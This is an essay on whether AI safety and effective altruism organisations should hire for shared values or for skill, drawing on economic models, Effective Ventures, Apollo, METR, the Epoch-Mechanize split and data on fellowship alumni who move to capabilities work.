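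Most employers want a mix of shared values and professional skill. An organiser at EA Serbia, a small branch of the movement, imagined scoring applicants out of ten for how "EA" they were. Some jobs might need a nine, but a six or even a three could be enough for others. For example, the person who plans an EA conference's programme has to know the movement well, unlike the person who sets up its payroll.

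People mean different things by "value-aligned". One employer may want someone who belongs to EA, while another may only want someone who hopes to prevent an AI catastrophe, for whatever reason. Neel Nanda would easily pass a test of concern about AI but fail one that required longtermism.

### Why shared goals can replace supervision

The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what an employer gains from staff who care about its mission. In their model, the employer can see whether a project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. It can offer a bonus for success, but a bigger bonus leaves less of the gain for the employer. A worker who cares about the mission also wants the project to succeed for its own sake, which does part of the bonus's job. If the worker has no very good offer elsewhere, the employer does best with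 this rule:

Bonus = ½ × (value of success to the employer − value of success to the worker)

Suppose success is worth $60,000 to the employer, and each $1,000 that success is worth to the worker raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The employer should offer a worker who cares only about money a $30,000 bonus for success, and that worker will succeed 30% of the time. A worker who cares about the mission, and so values success at $20,000 even without a bonus, should be offered only $20,000 and will succeed 40% of the time. After paying bonuses, the employer gains an average of $9,000 from the first worker and $16,000 from the second.

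The result changes when a worker has a very good outside offer, because the employer has to compete with it. A committed worker then accepts a smaller bonus but works no harder than anyone else. Many software engineers could get jobs at AI companies, so their commitment may save an AI safety organisation money without making them more productive.

Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see whether a project succeeded. In alignment research, people often can't, so an employer may have no result to reward. Without a bonus, the worker in the example who cares only about money has no reason to try, while the committed one still succeeds 20% of the time. The difference would be smaller among real professionals, who take pride in their work and have reputations to protect. But employers still have to rely more on what a person wants when that person's work is harder to judge.

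Staff also have to care about the employer's particular mission. Someone who went into AI to fight biased hiring software may be as sincere as a colleague who worries about losing control of AI, but still put less effort into that colleague's project. Besley and Ghatak point out that matching staff closely to a mission makes the mission harder to change. An organisation full of people who joined to prevent AI takeover may struggle to persuade them to work on preventing a coup by humans instead.

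Employers should give shared values more weight when the work is hard to check and when the person makes important decisions. A director who drops the wrong research programme can do more damage with that one decision than a careless accountant does in a year.

*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) draws a similar conclusion from experience. Robinson took over the American half of Effective Ventures (EV) in January 2023. EV was then the legal home of about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact and the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Robinson, researchers who compare causes for a funder need to share its values, because those values help determine which cause ranks highest. Shared values matter less for accountants, who can follow established methods, and even a very clever EA generalist won't match a trained accountant. Lawyers fall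 somewhere in between, since their advice affects what an organisation can say and do.

Applied to four posts in an AI safety organisation, the rule gives roughly this:

| Post | How easily others can check the work | What a bad decision can do | Weight on shared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | With difficulty, since the board learns most things from the director | Change what everyone works on | High, alongside management experience |
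| Research lead | With difficulty, and sometimes only after years | Waste a team's time, or help make AI more powerful | High |
| Engineer | Fairly easily, by testing the code | Usually little, but more if the engineer handles dangerous models | Moderate |
| Accountant | Easily, through audits and professional standards | Lose money or break the law | Low |

An accountant has to be honest, but someone can be honest without worrying about AI. Someone who credited Sam Bankman-Fried with much of their thinking on hiring said they mostly hired the most competent person, but gave shared values a lot of weight before letting anyone make big decisions or manage many people. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction shows that hiring people who share a leader's goals doesn't keep the leader honest. It may also make staff slower to suspect wrongdoing.

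### The costs of hiring for values

An employer that insists on shared values has fewer people to choose from. Suppose 200 qualified accountants would apply for a job and ten of them care about AI risk. If caring about AI risk is unrelated to skill, the most skilled of those ten will on average be better than about 91% of the 200. An employer that hires only from the ten has a 5% chance of getting the most skilled of all 200.

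People who have spent their careers in a young movement also tend to lack experience. EA has plenty of software engineers and economists but few people who have worked in human resources or managed large teams. In mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and no chief executive in Britain or the United States. Its boards made the major decisions, and in choosing their members EV had given more weight than it does now to backgrounds in fields such as philosophy and to familiarity with EA.

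After FTX collapsed, EV hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff. Both boards changed completely, and EV began to give more weight to operational experience when choosing board members. Robinson concluded that EA organisations often undervalue experience compared with intelligence and value alignment. But EV had grown very quickly, and an organisation full of experienced managers might also have put off hiring lawyers.

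When EV later looked for Robinson's replacement, it wanted someone with both operations experience and a good understanding of EA's unusual trade-offs. After a long search, it found nobody suitable. The small pool of candidates was probably only part of the reason, because EV was also closing down and its leaders' jobs were stressful and exposed to public criticism.

Hiring people who already know each other creates conflicts of interest. Before FTX collapsed, EV's board members included Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and Will MacAskill, who advised it. Britain's charity regulator found no sign that EV had failed to manage a conflict over the foundation's money. But Robinson describes a lasting trade-off, because the people who understand EA best are also the most likely to have friends or former colleagues among those their decisions affect.

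Committed staff may put up with bad treatment. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement*, by someone with over 20 years' experience in training and organisational change, describes "mission as alibi" cultures, where managers use the importance of the cause to excuse bullying or high turnover. The author thinks people who share an organisation's values are more willing to take low pay and stay when money is short, but still favours hiring them, partly because people who care deeply about a mission are often readier to challenge a bad decision. That seems more plausible for someone with savings and other offers than for a junior employee whose visa depends on the job.

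One post replied to an argument that organisations should avoid using value-aligned people for work that is easy to monitor, because such people are scarce. The post saw no reason to turn away a value-aligned candidate who was as capable as the others. Whether hiring one makes sense depends on what they would do otherwise. If a committed accountant could instead run a research team, hiring them to do the accounts wastes that ability. But few accountants could run a research team, and many AI safety jobs already attract hundreds of applicants.

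Testing for values also favours insiders and teaches applicants what to say, as it does in fellowships. A management consultant trying to move into AI safety suggested that employers test attitudes instead, by asking about specific things applicants had done. The consultant remembered a junior colleague who made a serious mistake the day before their firm submitted a bid worth over £20 million. The colleague admitted it, then worked until they had recovered the missing information and shown that none of it had leaked. An employer can ask about an episode like this and check the answer with a referee, which is harder to do with a statement of concern about extinction.

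### The costs of hiring for skill alone

One critic of EA hiring thought EA organisations could fill many of their operations jobs by finding people who have done similar jobs and paying them. The critic pointed out that Coca-Cola hires this way and doesn't look for people with a deep love of fizzy drinks.

Another person replied that growing organisations often fail because staff benefit themselves at the organisation's expense. They exaggerate their results, ask for assistants they don't need, or choose projects that will look good until they have moved on. Coca-Cola is partly protected because it can see whether it is making money. An AI safety organisation has no comparable measure, so a research lead who wants a bigger team can always argue that the mission requires one.

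An organisation's purpose can also change gradually as it hires. Suppose it starts with ten people who all share a mission, doubles in size every year, and fills half of its new jobs with people who share that mission. After three years, only 45 of its 80 staff will share it, and all 80 may have a say in choosing the next 80. The founders might not notice the change in the first year, when three quarters of the staff still agree with them. The change could be an improvement if the original mission was mistaken or the newcomers know something the founders don't.

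### Outside experts at Effective Ventures and EA Serbia

A former colleague of Robinson's at EV had also wanted it to hire more outside experts. To support the case, this person listed every major problem they knew EV had run into and noted whether experts from outside EA had helped. The experts had done better than EA members in some cases, but in about as many they hadn't. Someone else did the same exercise and found equally mixed results, with striking examples on both sides.

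This is the most direct evidence on whether outside experts help, and it weakens Robinson's conclusion. But neither person published a list of cases, so nobody else can check their judgments. EV may also have called in experts only after a problem had become serious, when anyone would have struggled. A lawyer who could have prevented a crisis by writing a better policy two years earlier may not be much help once it has begun. Robinson adds that EV's outside lawyers varied a lot in quality and that EV chose some of them in a hurry.

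One reply was that both views could be right. EV had favoured shared values so strongly that more expertise would have helped, but an organisation of only outside experts would have had its own problems.

EA Serbia had struggled to attract members, so it hired two part-time employees with charity experience and no connection to EA. One worked on marketing and social media, the other on outreach and relations with other organisations. Both took the group's introductory EA course in their first month. The organiser says their skills made a huge difference to outreach, and that one of them now spreads EA ideas among professional contacts.

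An employer can sometimes hire for skill and teach the mission afterwards. The evidence for this is one organiser's account, without figures, of two hires whose work was fairly easy to check. A month of reading can teach a marketer what a group stands for, but it may not give a research lead good judgement about which problems matter, or make someone care who didn't before.

### What AI safety employers ask for

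Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, openly looks for shared values. *Careers at Apollo* lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities the organisation wants, and defines it as an "authentic motivation to work on AI safety", including on the risk of losing control of AI. Apollo asks about this in a 30-minute screening call and again in an hour-long final interview with its leaders. In between, applicants spend two hours or more on a task at home and usually have three interviews about the job itself.

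The requirement appears to apply to every job, since Apollo lists other qualities, such as engineering excellence, only for technical roles. But Apollo writes more about skill in its advertisements for particular jobs. In *Apollo Research (AI Safety evals) is hiring across evals* (December 2025), it wanted its first full-time legal employee to have experience in a law firm or a company's legal team and to work quickly. *Apollo Research's Finance Associate* (2026) describes the accounting duties and offers £220 to £280 a day. EA's main website carried that advertisement, so people already interested in EA were more likely to see it, whatever Apollo asked for.

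METR seems to rely more on watching people work. *METR's Careers* page describes coding tests, take-home tasks, behavioural interviews and a paid trial of about two days in METR's office. It lists no required motive, though interviewers may well ask about one. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and *METR's Member of Technical Staff* gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000. At these salaries, applicants don't have to prove their commitment by giving up money, and METR can attract good engineers who care only a little about its mission.

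METR does expect researchers to understand that mission. In *METR's Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR asks for people who think about how their results will apply to future models and how a project relates to tests of alignment. It also wants research managers who can turn broad goals into projects that serve the mission. These requirements partly test values, because someone who has never worried about more powerful AI will probably answer badly, though a careerist who has studied the subject could still do well. They also test skill, and an interviewer can judge the answers without guessing how the applicant feels.

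METR used more familiar language in 2024, when *METR's Technical Recruiter* asked for someone to seek out "mission-aligned professionals" as well as AI researchers and engineers. The current pages don't show whether METR now cares less about mission alignment or only writes about it differently.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

The nonprofit Epoch AI shows what can happen when an organisation funded largely by people worried about AI doesn't require its staff to share that worry. Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and others founded it in 2022. It collects data on how much computing power AI companies use, tests what their models can do, and forecasts how AI will develop. A critic later put its funding from Open Philanthropy at $9 million. Epoch also raised money and recruited staff on the EA Forum.

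Safety researchers used Epoch's work to judge how soon dangerous AI might arrive, but the same work can help a company plan a more powerful model. Commenters raised this problem from the start, including a reader of *Announcing Epoch* who warned that research on AI trends could do harm by getting more people excited about building larger models.

In April 2025, Besiroglu announced a company, Mechanize, with two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. They planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do people's jobs, and eventually enable "the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that Mechanize measured its potential market by the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay about another month. Mechanize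 planned to start with office work and soon concentrated on software engineering, which could also speed up AI research.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Others suspected that research paid for by safety donors had been helping to make AI more powerful all along. Epoch's X account reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some people took as approval. But critics in the forum discussions didn't identify any promise the three had broken or any confidential information they had misused.

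The founders had also been fairly open about their views. Barnett had argued on the EA Forum for years. He believed faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them. One of the founders thought artificial general intelligence was 30 to 40 years away. People who felt betrayed may have assumed that anyone who worked on AI forecasting with safety funding must share their fears.

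Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but his own views surprised some of its supporters. He wrote that he saw a 15% chance of AI turning out badly for humanity, worried more about concentrated power than a violent takeover, and on balance supported faster development. He said he had become more sceptical about AI risk while running Epoch, and that its staff held a range of views.

Sevilla also said he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. Someone who cares only about people now alive can reasonably agree, while a longtermist who believed those numbers would almost certainly accept the delay. MacAskill had warned about this kind of disagreement, though Sevilla added that he didn't expect anyone to face this choice.

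But longtermism alone wouldn't have settled the disagreement. Barnett's argument depended largely on the factual claim that faster AI wouldn't predictably make the long-term future much worse. A longtermist who accepted that claim could also have started Mechanize. Someone with no interest in future generations who thought AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone within ten years would probably have refused to join it.

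People who knew Sevilla's work disagreed about whether existential risk motivated him. Some thought his posts plainly rejected the concern. Others thought he sincerely cared about it but also had other values and different beliefs about what would help. Both groups were reading the same public statements and had more material than most job interviews provide, so an interviewer would probably find an applicant's values at least as hard to judge.

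### Whether a hiring policy would have prevented Mechanize

Hiring for skill alone would not have prevented it. The founders' skill in measuring and forecasting AI made them credible when they announced a company to build tests and training environments.

A values test might have kept out Barnett, if Epoch had asked the right questions and he already held these views when he was hired. It's less clear how a test would have worked for Besiroglu, who helped found the organisation, because only the other founders and perhaps a funder could have interviewed him. Even a perfect test at the start would have needed repeating, because people can change their minds, as Sevilla did, and someone who answers honestly in 2022 may believe something different by 2025.

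A stricter test would also have made Epoch worse at its job. If a forecasting organisation hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon, readers can't tell whether its forecasts come from the evidence or from the hiring. Epoch's reports were useful to people worried about AI partly because some of its staff didn't share that worry. *Epoch AI's Join us in understanding the path of AI* still describes a "curiosity-driven" team and doesn't call for applicants who share a view of the risks.

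One critic argued that it is short-sighted for an employer to consider only what people do while they work there. A job also gives them skills, contacts and a reputation, so the employer should ask whether it wants them to have more influence afterwards. The critic didn't think everyone had to agree about AI risk, and would have been happy to give influence to an honest, wise and responsible person with very different views. The critic wanted to prevent people from using a safety organisation's trust and resources to profit from speeding up AI.

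Employers could set rules about conduct instead of testing applicants' beliefs. Epoch, for example, could have hired sceptics who agreed not to go straight from a safety-funded project to a company that used similar work to make AI more powerful. Many governments similarly make departing officials wait before taking certain jobs. But courts in some places won't enforce such agreements, and it would be hard to define which companies count. People who think faster AI is good for the world would also be the least willing to sign, so the rule might exclude the same sceptics as a values test.

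Epoch could also have been more careful about which projects it took on. A test of how well AI agents can use a computer helps safety researchers anticipate what agents will be able to do, but it also gives developers a score to improve. Turning down some of this work would have limited the benefit to AI companies even if no employee left. But it would also have made Epoch's picture of AI progress less complete, and Mechanize's founders could still have started the company with what they knew.

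Funders probably had the best chance of changing the outcome. Open Philanthropy could have asked Epoch's leaders each year whether their views on AI risk had changed, and made smaller grants for particular projects instead of funding the whole organisation. One person in the debate asked whether a nonprofit whose views change should offer to return unspent money. In February 2023, Epoch was trying to raise enough to last until September 2025, long enough for its leaders to change their minds while still spending the original donations. Shorter grants would have let donors leave earlier, but would have made it riskier for Epoch's researchers to tell a funder that they had become less worried about AI.

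## How many recruits end up making AI more capable

The three founders of Mechanize forecast AI with funding from safety donors before they began building tools to automate people's jobs, but three cases are too few to show how common such moves are. In published counts, between 1% and about 10% of former fellows work on capabilities, depending on who is included and how capabilities work is defined. Even at 10%, a fellowship would do net harm only if each of those people did several times as much harm as a safety researcher prevents. That seems unlikely for most of them, but a few people can have a far larger effect than the rest.

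### How safety recruits come to do capabilities work

Some recruits train for AI safety and then can't find a job in it, even when employers are expanding. Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, from January 2026, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that the non-profit FAR AI was doubling. But one person on the Anthropic team already had 18 people reporting to them, and employers short of supervisors often turned down people who had retrained for only a few months. Those people had still learned to train and test language models, skills that companies building more powerful AI will pay for.

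One former fellow told MATS in 2024 that they had been applying for safety jobs "for years" and found short-term grants too stressful. Another person has suggested that safety organisations hire more people than they need, so that nobody leaves the field for lack of a job. A critic objected that this would reward anyone who looked likely to go into capabilities work, and expected it to push some people in that direction.

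Pay attracts people to AI companies, though not directly to capabilities work. According to Kidd, the companies pay their safety staff as well as everyone else. He guessed that a junior engineer there might earn around $350,000, while the nonprofit FAR AI had been paying its research scientists $100,000 to $170,000. He called the difference a "nonprofit tax".

A safety researcher at a company can move to another team without changing employer or taking a pay cut. The teams can also overlap. One former MATS fellow described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". A model gets much of its ability from pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. None of the published counts tracks moves between teams, in either direction.

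Recruits can also make AI more capable without leaving safety research. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed it to make AI do what people want. It also helped turn programs that predicted text into assistants that followed instructions, which made ChatGPT possible and brought a lot of money into AI.

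Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", because people use a system more once they can steer it. He was evenly split on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it. He also argued that stronger models had made some safety research possible, including the first interesting experiments in which AI systems debate each other. The host, Nathan Labenz, was more worried about the current plan to have AI do much of the alignment research, which he found uncomfortably close to AI improving itself.

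### What the published counts include

| Count | People covered | What counted as capabilities work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four rounds | The person chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" | 1.4% |
| The same survey with two late answers | 74 alumni | As above | 4.1% |
| Clay's review of profiles | 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes | A job at a leading AI company outside its safety teams | 4.5% |
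| MATS career data, 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | Not defined | One for every eight in safety, or about 10% |

The 2024 survey went to people who had attended MATS between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 46% of them answered. Of those who answered, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and 29% did alignment research independently. Together they make up the 78% that MATS reports as working on alignment. The 1.4% working on capabilities was one person.

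MATS originally reported 7%, or five people, then published a correction that removed four of them. Two hadn't completed the programme by the survey's cut-off, and two had answered only in September 2024, after MATS had gathered the data for its statistics. Restoring just the two late answers gives three people out of 74, though MATS reasonably objects that other alumni also answered late and would have to be restored too. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic. The third worked at an incubator on "AI safety-boosting startups", which doesn't sound like capabilities work.

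The roughly 85 alumni who didn't answer the MATS survey could change the estimate more than the correction does. Someone who had left safety for a capabilities job had less reason to respond. If 10% of the nonrespondents worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni would be about 6%, and if 20% did, it would be between 11% and 12%. The 78% may also be less stable than it looks, since independent researchers often live on grants that run out.

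Clay's 4.5% figure (around 30 people) came from the same profiles he used to study repeat fellowships. He counted people at leading AI companies unless they were explicitly on a safety team. That definition could include a company's lawyers and policy staff, and it misses anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller firm. Clay used AI tools and quick personal judgements, and he offers the result only as a rough guide.

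His nine programmes also include policy and journalism fellowships, whose fellows are less likely to have the skills to build AI models. If all 30 people came from the 301 fellows at MATS and two other technical programmes, they would make up about 10% of those fellows.

The latest figure comes from the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in March 2026. A commenter who presumably works at MATS, since they called its graduates "our alumni", wrote that its career data showed eight graduates in safety roles for every one in capabilities. MATS separately says that about 80% of its 446 fellows now work in AI safety or security. Together, these figures imply that about 45 fellows, or 10%, work on capabilities.

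Forty-five people over the first eight or nine rounds would be about five per round, which is more than MATS once expected. In 2023 Kidd considered it very unlikely that each round would produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers.

The rise from 1.4% to 10% can't be attributed to recruiting outside effective altruism. Early fellows have had more time to change jobs, the two figures come from different methods, and the survey missed more than half of the people it was meant to cover. MATS could separate these explanations by publishing career data for each round, along with how fellows first heard of AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often EA recruits and other recruits go into capabilities work.

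MATS's 2025 survey of 123 alumni, which probably over-represents the successful ones, can't settle the question either. Its employer categories overlap so much that they are hard to interpret. Across the 106 people whose round MATS could identify, the percentages imply that 101 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a leading AI company, so at least 81 must have been counted in both categories. The percentages don't show how many of the 86 worked on safety.

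### How much harm would cancel the benefit

Suppose that 100 people complete a fellowship, after which 80 do safety work, ten do capabilities work and ten do something else. Assume for now that none of them would have worked in AI without the programme. It then does net harm only if:

10 × harm done by one capabilities researcher > 80 × harm prevented by one safety researcher

One capabilities researcher would therefore have to do more than eight times the harm that one safety researcher prevents.

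In the published estimates, though, one safety researcher far outweighs one capabilities researcher. Kidd wrote in 2023 that one additional typical MATS fellow in safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. He thought that most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation, which he considered pointless, and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. The commenter who gave the eight-to-one figure in 2026 thought one safety researcher probably made up for closer to 100 in capabilities, though a rate of ten "isn't crazy". The ten capabilities recruits would cancel the work of two safety recruits at five to one, or a tenth of one safety recruit's work at 100 to one.

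These are guesses, but a simple argument supports a number around ten. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

A better ratio doesn't by itself make anyone safer, because the extra capabilities researchers also bring dangerous AI closer. But suppose that dangerous AI is 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work away, and that safety depends on how much safety work people finish first. With the original numbers, dangerous AI arrives in ten years, after 10,000 researcher-years of safety work. With 500 more people on each side, it arrives about six months sooner, but after nearly 14,300 researcher-years of safety work. The programme would need to add only 50 safety researchers to offset the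 500 extra capabilities researchers. In this model, one extra safety researcher makes up for ten extra capabilities researchers because the capabilities field is ten times as large.

The true rate could be higher if AI progress depends more on computing power than on the number of researchers, since an extra researcher would speed it up less. It could be lower if much of the important safety research has to wait for more advanced models, because safety researchers could do less useful work in the earlier years. The model also leaves out other things that take time, such as writing laws and negotiating treaties.

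All the published rates are for typical capabilities researchers, and former fellows may not be typical. Someone who works on pretraining at Anthropic probably does more to advance AI than someone improving a photo filter. But at Kidd's lower rate of five to one, each of the ten capabilities recruits would have to advance AI as much as 40 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out the programme's benefit.

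Side effects of safety research reduce the margin further. If each of the 80 safety recruits speeds up AI a fifth as much as a capabilities recruit does, together they have the same effect as 16 more capabilities recruits. The break-even point then falls from eight to about three. If only eight of the 80 did anything useful for safety and the others had no effect, the break-even point would be 0.8.

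A commenter on Bergal's post was particularly worried about alignment research that makes today's models reliable but won't work on much more capable ones. Such research could help companies sell their products and develop the next generation sooner. In the most extreme version of this view, most alignment research does harm, and training more people to do it makes things worse no matter how few of them join capabilities teams. The commenter no longer believed this but knew people who did.

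### What recruits would have done otherwise

A capabilities job counts against a fellowship only if the fellow wouldn't have taken a similar one anyway. Kidd argued in 2023 that most MATS fellows would have ended up working in AI even without MATS, because mentors generally chose technically skilled people who were already involved in AI.

One reader thought MATS needn't worry about drawing people into AI, because by 2023 anyone who wanted money or status could see that AI was a good place to find them. A MATS representative agreed that the programme added little to the excitement about AI. But it gave people unusually easy access to mentors at the leading AI companies, so it could still help an ambitious researcher who had no interest in preventing a catastrophe.

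The invented figures below compare two groups of recruits that both end up with 80 people in safety and ten in capabilities.

| 100 recruits | Would have done safety work anyway | Would have done capabilities work anyway | Change caused by the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning students heading for AI companies | 20 | 60 | 60 more in safety, 50 fewer in capabilities |
| People already committed to AI safety | 75 | 2 | 5 more in safety, 8 more in capabilities |

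The programme adds machine-learning students to safety and takes them away from capabilities. With the committed people, it adds more people to capabilities than to safety, perhaps because a strong CV and new contacts bring them job offers they wouldn't have had. In that case, the programme would do net harm if one capabilities researcher did more than about 0.6 times the harm that one safety researcher prevents. At Kidd's rates, which imply 0.1 to 0.2 times, it would still do some good, though much less than one would expect from a count of 80 safety researchers.

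Recruits who already believe in effective altruism or longtermism may be more likely to stay in safety, but many of them would have gone into it anyway. A computer scientist who had planned to join an AI company and has never thought about future generations may be a better person to recruit, even if they are more likely to leave safety later. If half of such recruits went back to capabilities work, the other half would still be working on safety instead.

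The argument doesn't extend to people who had no plans to work in AI. They may become more common now that MATS accepts researchers new to machine learning. If a physicist learns to train language models on a fellowship and then joins a pretraining team, the programme may well have caused the move. One fellow from the early rounds said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and put the chance that this was a good thing at less than 70%.

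### Founders and breakthroughs

An average over a few hundred fellows can leave out the person with the largest effect. A commenter in the same discussion, possibly the one who gave the eight-to-one figure, argued that efforts to get people working on existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies are counted, the commenter said, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

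Some history supports this. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 after warning publicly that AI could threaten humanity. Dario Amodei and several colleagues, who also worried about the dangers, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Labenz recalled that even people with strict views on AI safety had accepted one argument for Anthropic, that researchers need the most advanced models to study their dangers.

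A fellowship that screened applicants for deep concern about AI risk would not have kept these founders out, and would have eagerly accepted some of them. Their concern even gave them a reason to build advanced AI that an indifferent engineer wouldn't have had, since they could hope to be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it first. Shared beliefs may reduce the number of people who move into capabilities work for the money, but they didn't prevent these founders' decisions, which probably mattered most.

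Others in the discussion thought this count was unfair. One replied that if field-building gets blamed for the companies, it should also get credit for the wider movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. Without the companies or the movement, this person argued, the world would probably face the same dangers a little later and much less prepared. They also expected any speedup to matter less from then on, because so many people with no interest in catastrophic risk were already investing in AI. Bergal also believes that work on catastrophic risk has done more good than harm, even counting Sam Bankman-Fried, but describes this as an intuition and gives no figures.

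Suppose that of 1,000 recruits, 800 do safety work, 100 do ordinary capabilities work, and one founds a major AI company. If five capabilities researchers offset the work of one safety researcher, the 100 offset the work of 20, which leaves 780. To offset the work of those 780, the founder would have to speed up AI as much as 3,900 typical capabilities researchers. A company with thousands of staff that pushed its rivals to move faster could do that, but only if nobody else would have started a similar one soon afterwards.

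Some recruits also make exceptional contributions to safety. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate to join MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was testing models properly for deception, and founded Apollo Research. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have helped found AI safety startups. The best and worst outcomes are both too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from 446 people.

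One participant in the discussion thought you could predict which field-building would turn out very badly. The warning sign was a programme that mostly sent people to places that would reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. A better programme gave them jobs helping others understand what was happening. By this standard, a fellow who joins METR to test AI companies' models is a better outcome than one who joins one of those companies, even on its safety team.

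### Safety teams inside AI companies

The MATS survey classifies most fellows who joined the companies' safety teams as alignment researchers. Whether that classification is right depends on how much good they can do inside the companies.

Kidd thinks some research needs access to the newest models, especially research on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. Much of the research on how models work internally does not, because researchers can use freely available models that are only somewhat less capable. He also sees value in a company that keeps up with its competitors while making a safer product, because regulators and insurers could then hold the others to the same standard, and nobody could say it was impossible to meet. But he calls the race between the companies very reckless and thinks governments will have to slow it down.

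A critic who advises software engineers credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some of the most important alignment research, but objects that far more people at these companies work on making AI more powerful and will use any safety result that helps them do it. An independent researcher who publishes the same result also helps the companies, though perhaps less quickly, and their competitors and critics can read it too.

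Another critic has called AI safety within EA "a talent program for Anthropic", but someone in the same exchange had the impression that EA members made up less than a quarter of the teams that handle misuse at the leading companies and more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects this person had worked on. If that is typical, people who came through EA may be less attracted by pay and status than other recruits. But someone active in EA would naturally end up on projects with many other EA members.

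The result can depend more on how people judge these teams than on how many recruits openly work on capabilities. Suppose half of the 80 safety recruits in the earlier example work at AI companies. If their work makes no difference, the break-even point falls from eight to four. If each of them does as much harm as a capabilities researcher, 40 recruits help and 50 do harm, and the break-even point falls to 0.8.

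In 2024, a reader asked MATS how many of its alumni worked at AI companies in any role. MATS replied that it was looking up where each had gone and would publish the answer separately. A list of alumni's employers and teams for each round would show how many people the disagreement is about.

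## Whether recruits choose the most important problems

A researcher can spend a whole career in AI safety without helping to make AI more capable and still achieve little, because the problem they worked on didn't matter much. Effective altruism was supposed to guard against this by teaching people to compare problems before choosing one. Recruits who never learned to do this may work just as hard on less useful problems.

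### What prioritisation asks of a researcher

To compare problems, a researcher estimates how much good it would do to solve each one, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how many people already work on it. A common way to combine these estimates is:

Benefit of one more person = benefit of solving the whole problem × share of it that doubling the effort would solve ÷ number of people already working on it

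The figures below are invented.

| Problem | Cut in the risk of catastrophe if solved | Share that doubling the effort would solve | People working on it | Cut in risk from one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 2 percentage points | 10% | 400 | 5 in a million |
| Obscure | 1 percentage point | 10% | 40 | 25 in a million |
| Obscure, after 360 people join | 1 percentage point | 10% | 400 | 2.5 in a million |

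The obscure problem is half as large but has a tenth as many people, so a newcomer does five times as much good there. Once 360 others have made the same choice, the next person should choose the well-known problem. Someone who compared the problems only in their first year would miss the change.

In practice all of these numbers are guesses. Prioritisation takes skill at guessing and a commitment to act on the results, even if that means giving up a subject after years of work.

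*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind changed which problems it worked on. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, or work out in detail how they produce their answers. Over about a year, it moved to problems it thought people would have to solve for advanced AI to go well, and chose among them partly based on what the team was unusually good at.

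Nanda isn't a longtermist, so a researcher can evidently choose the most important problems without accepting longtermism. But Nanda came into the field through EA, so he isn't an example of someone who learned to do this elsewhere.

### A paper or an operations job

Suppose a fellow finishes three months at MATS with an interesting result about how language models store facts. The fellow could spend the next six months turning it into an interpretability paper for a major conference, or accept an offer to run operations at a small organisation that tests AI models.

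Two other teams are close to the same result, and the fellow guesses that 70% of the paper's contribution will appear anyway. Six months of work would therefore add about 1.8 months' worth of new research.

The small organisation has 12 researchers, who each lose a tenth of their time to hiring, contracts and computing bills. A good operations manager could recover all of that time, or 7.2 months of research over the half-year. The next-best candidate would recover about two thirds of it, so the fellow would add 2.4 months.

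On these figures the operations job is slightly better, provided the two kinds of research matter equally. The paper would be the better choice if the fellow were no better at operations than the next candidate, or if the result had a real chance of helping people detect deception by AI systems. A policy job would be harder to compare with either, because most proposals for new rules fail, but one that passes could affect every AI company.

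The paper would do more for the fellow's career. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, more than 60% of the fellows in that round said at the end that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. A paper would help with that, whereas few people outside the small organisation would notice that its researchers had gained half a day a week.

### Why newcomers may follow mentors and fashion

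Someone who joins AI safety because neural networks fascinate them may never make this kind of comparison. They can apply to a mentor whose work they admire, use whatever method is popular that year, and judge their progress by the papers they publish. The fear is that a field full of such people would produce a lot of good research on questions that don't matter much.

Fellowships give people reasons to behave this way. Anthropic has its fellows work on some of its highest-priority safety questions, and reports that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from the programme. A publication rate measures how many fellows finished something worth sharing, but not whether they could have used their time better elsewhere. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that many fellows who stayed on after the main programme said the extension was often the only place they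 produced work that others could easily judge.

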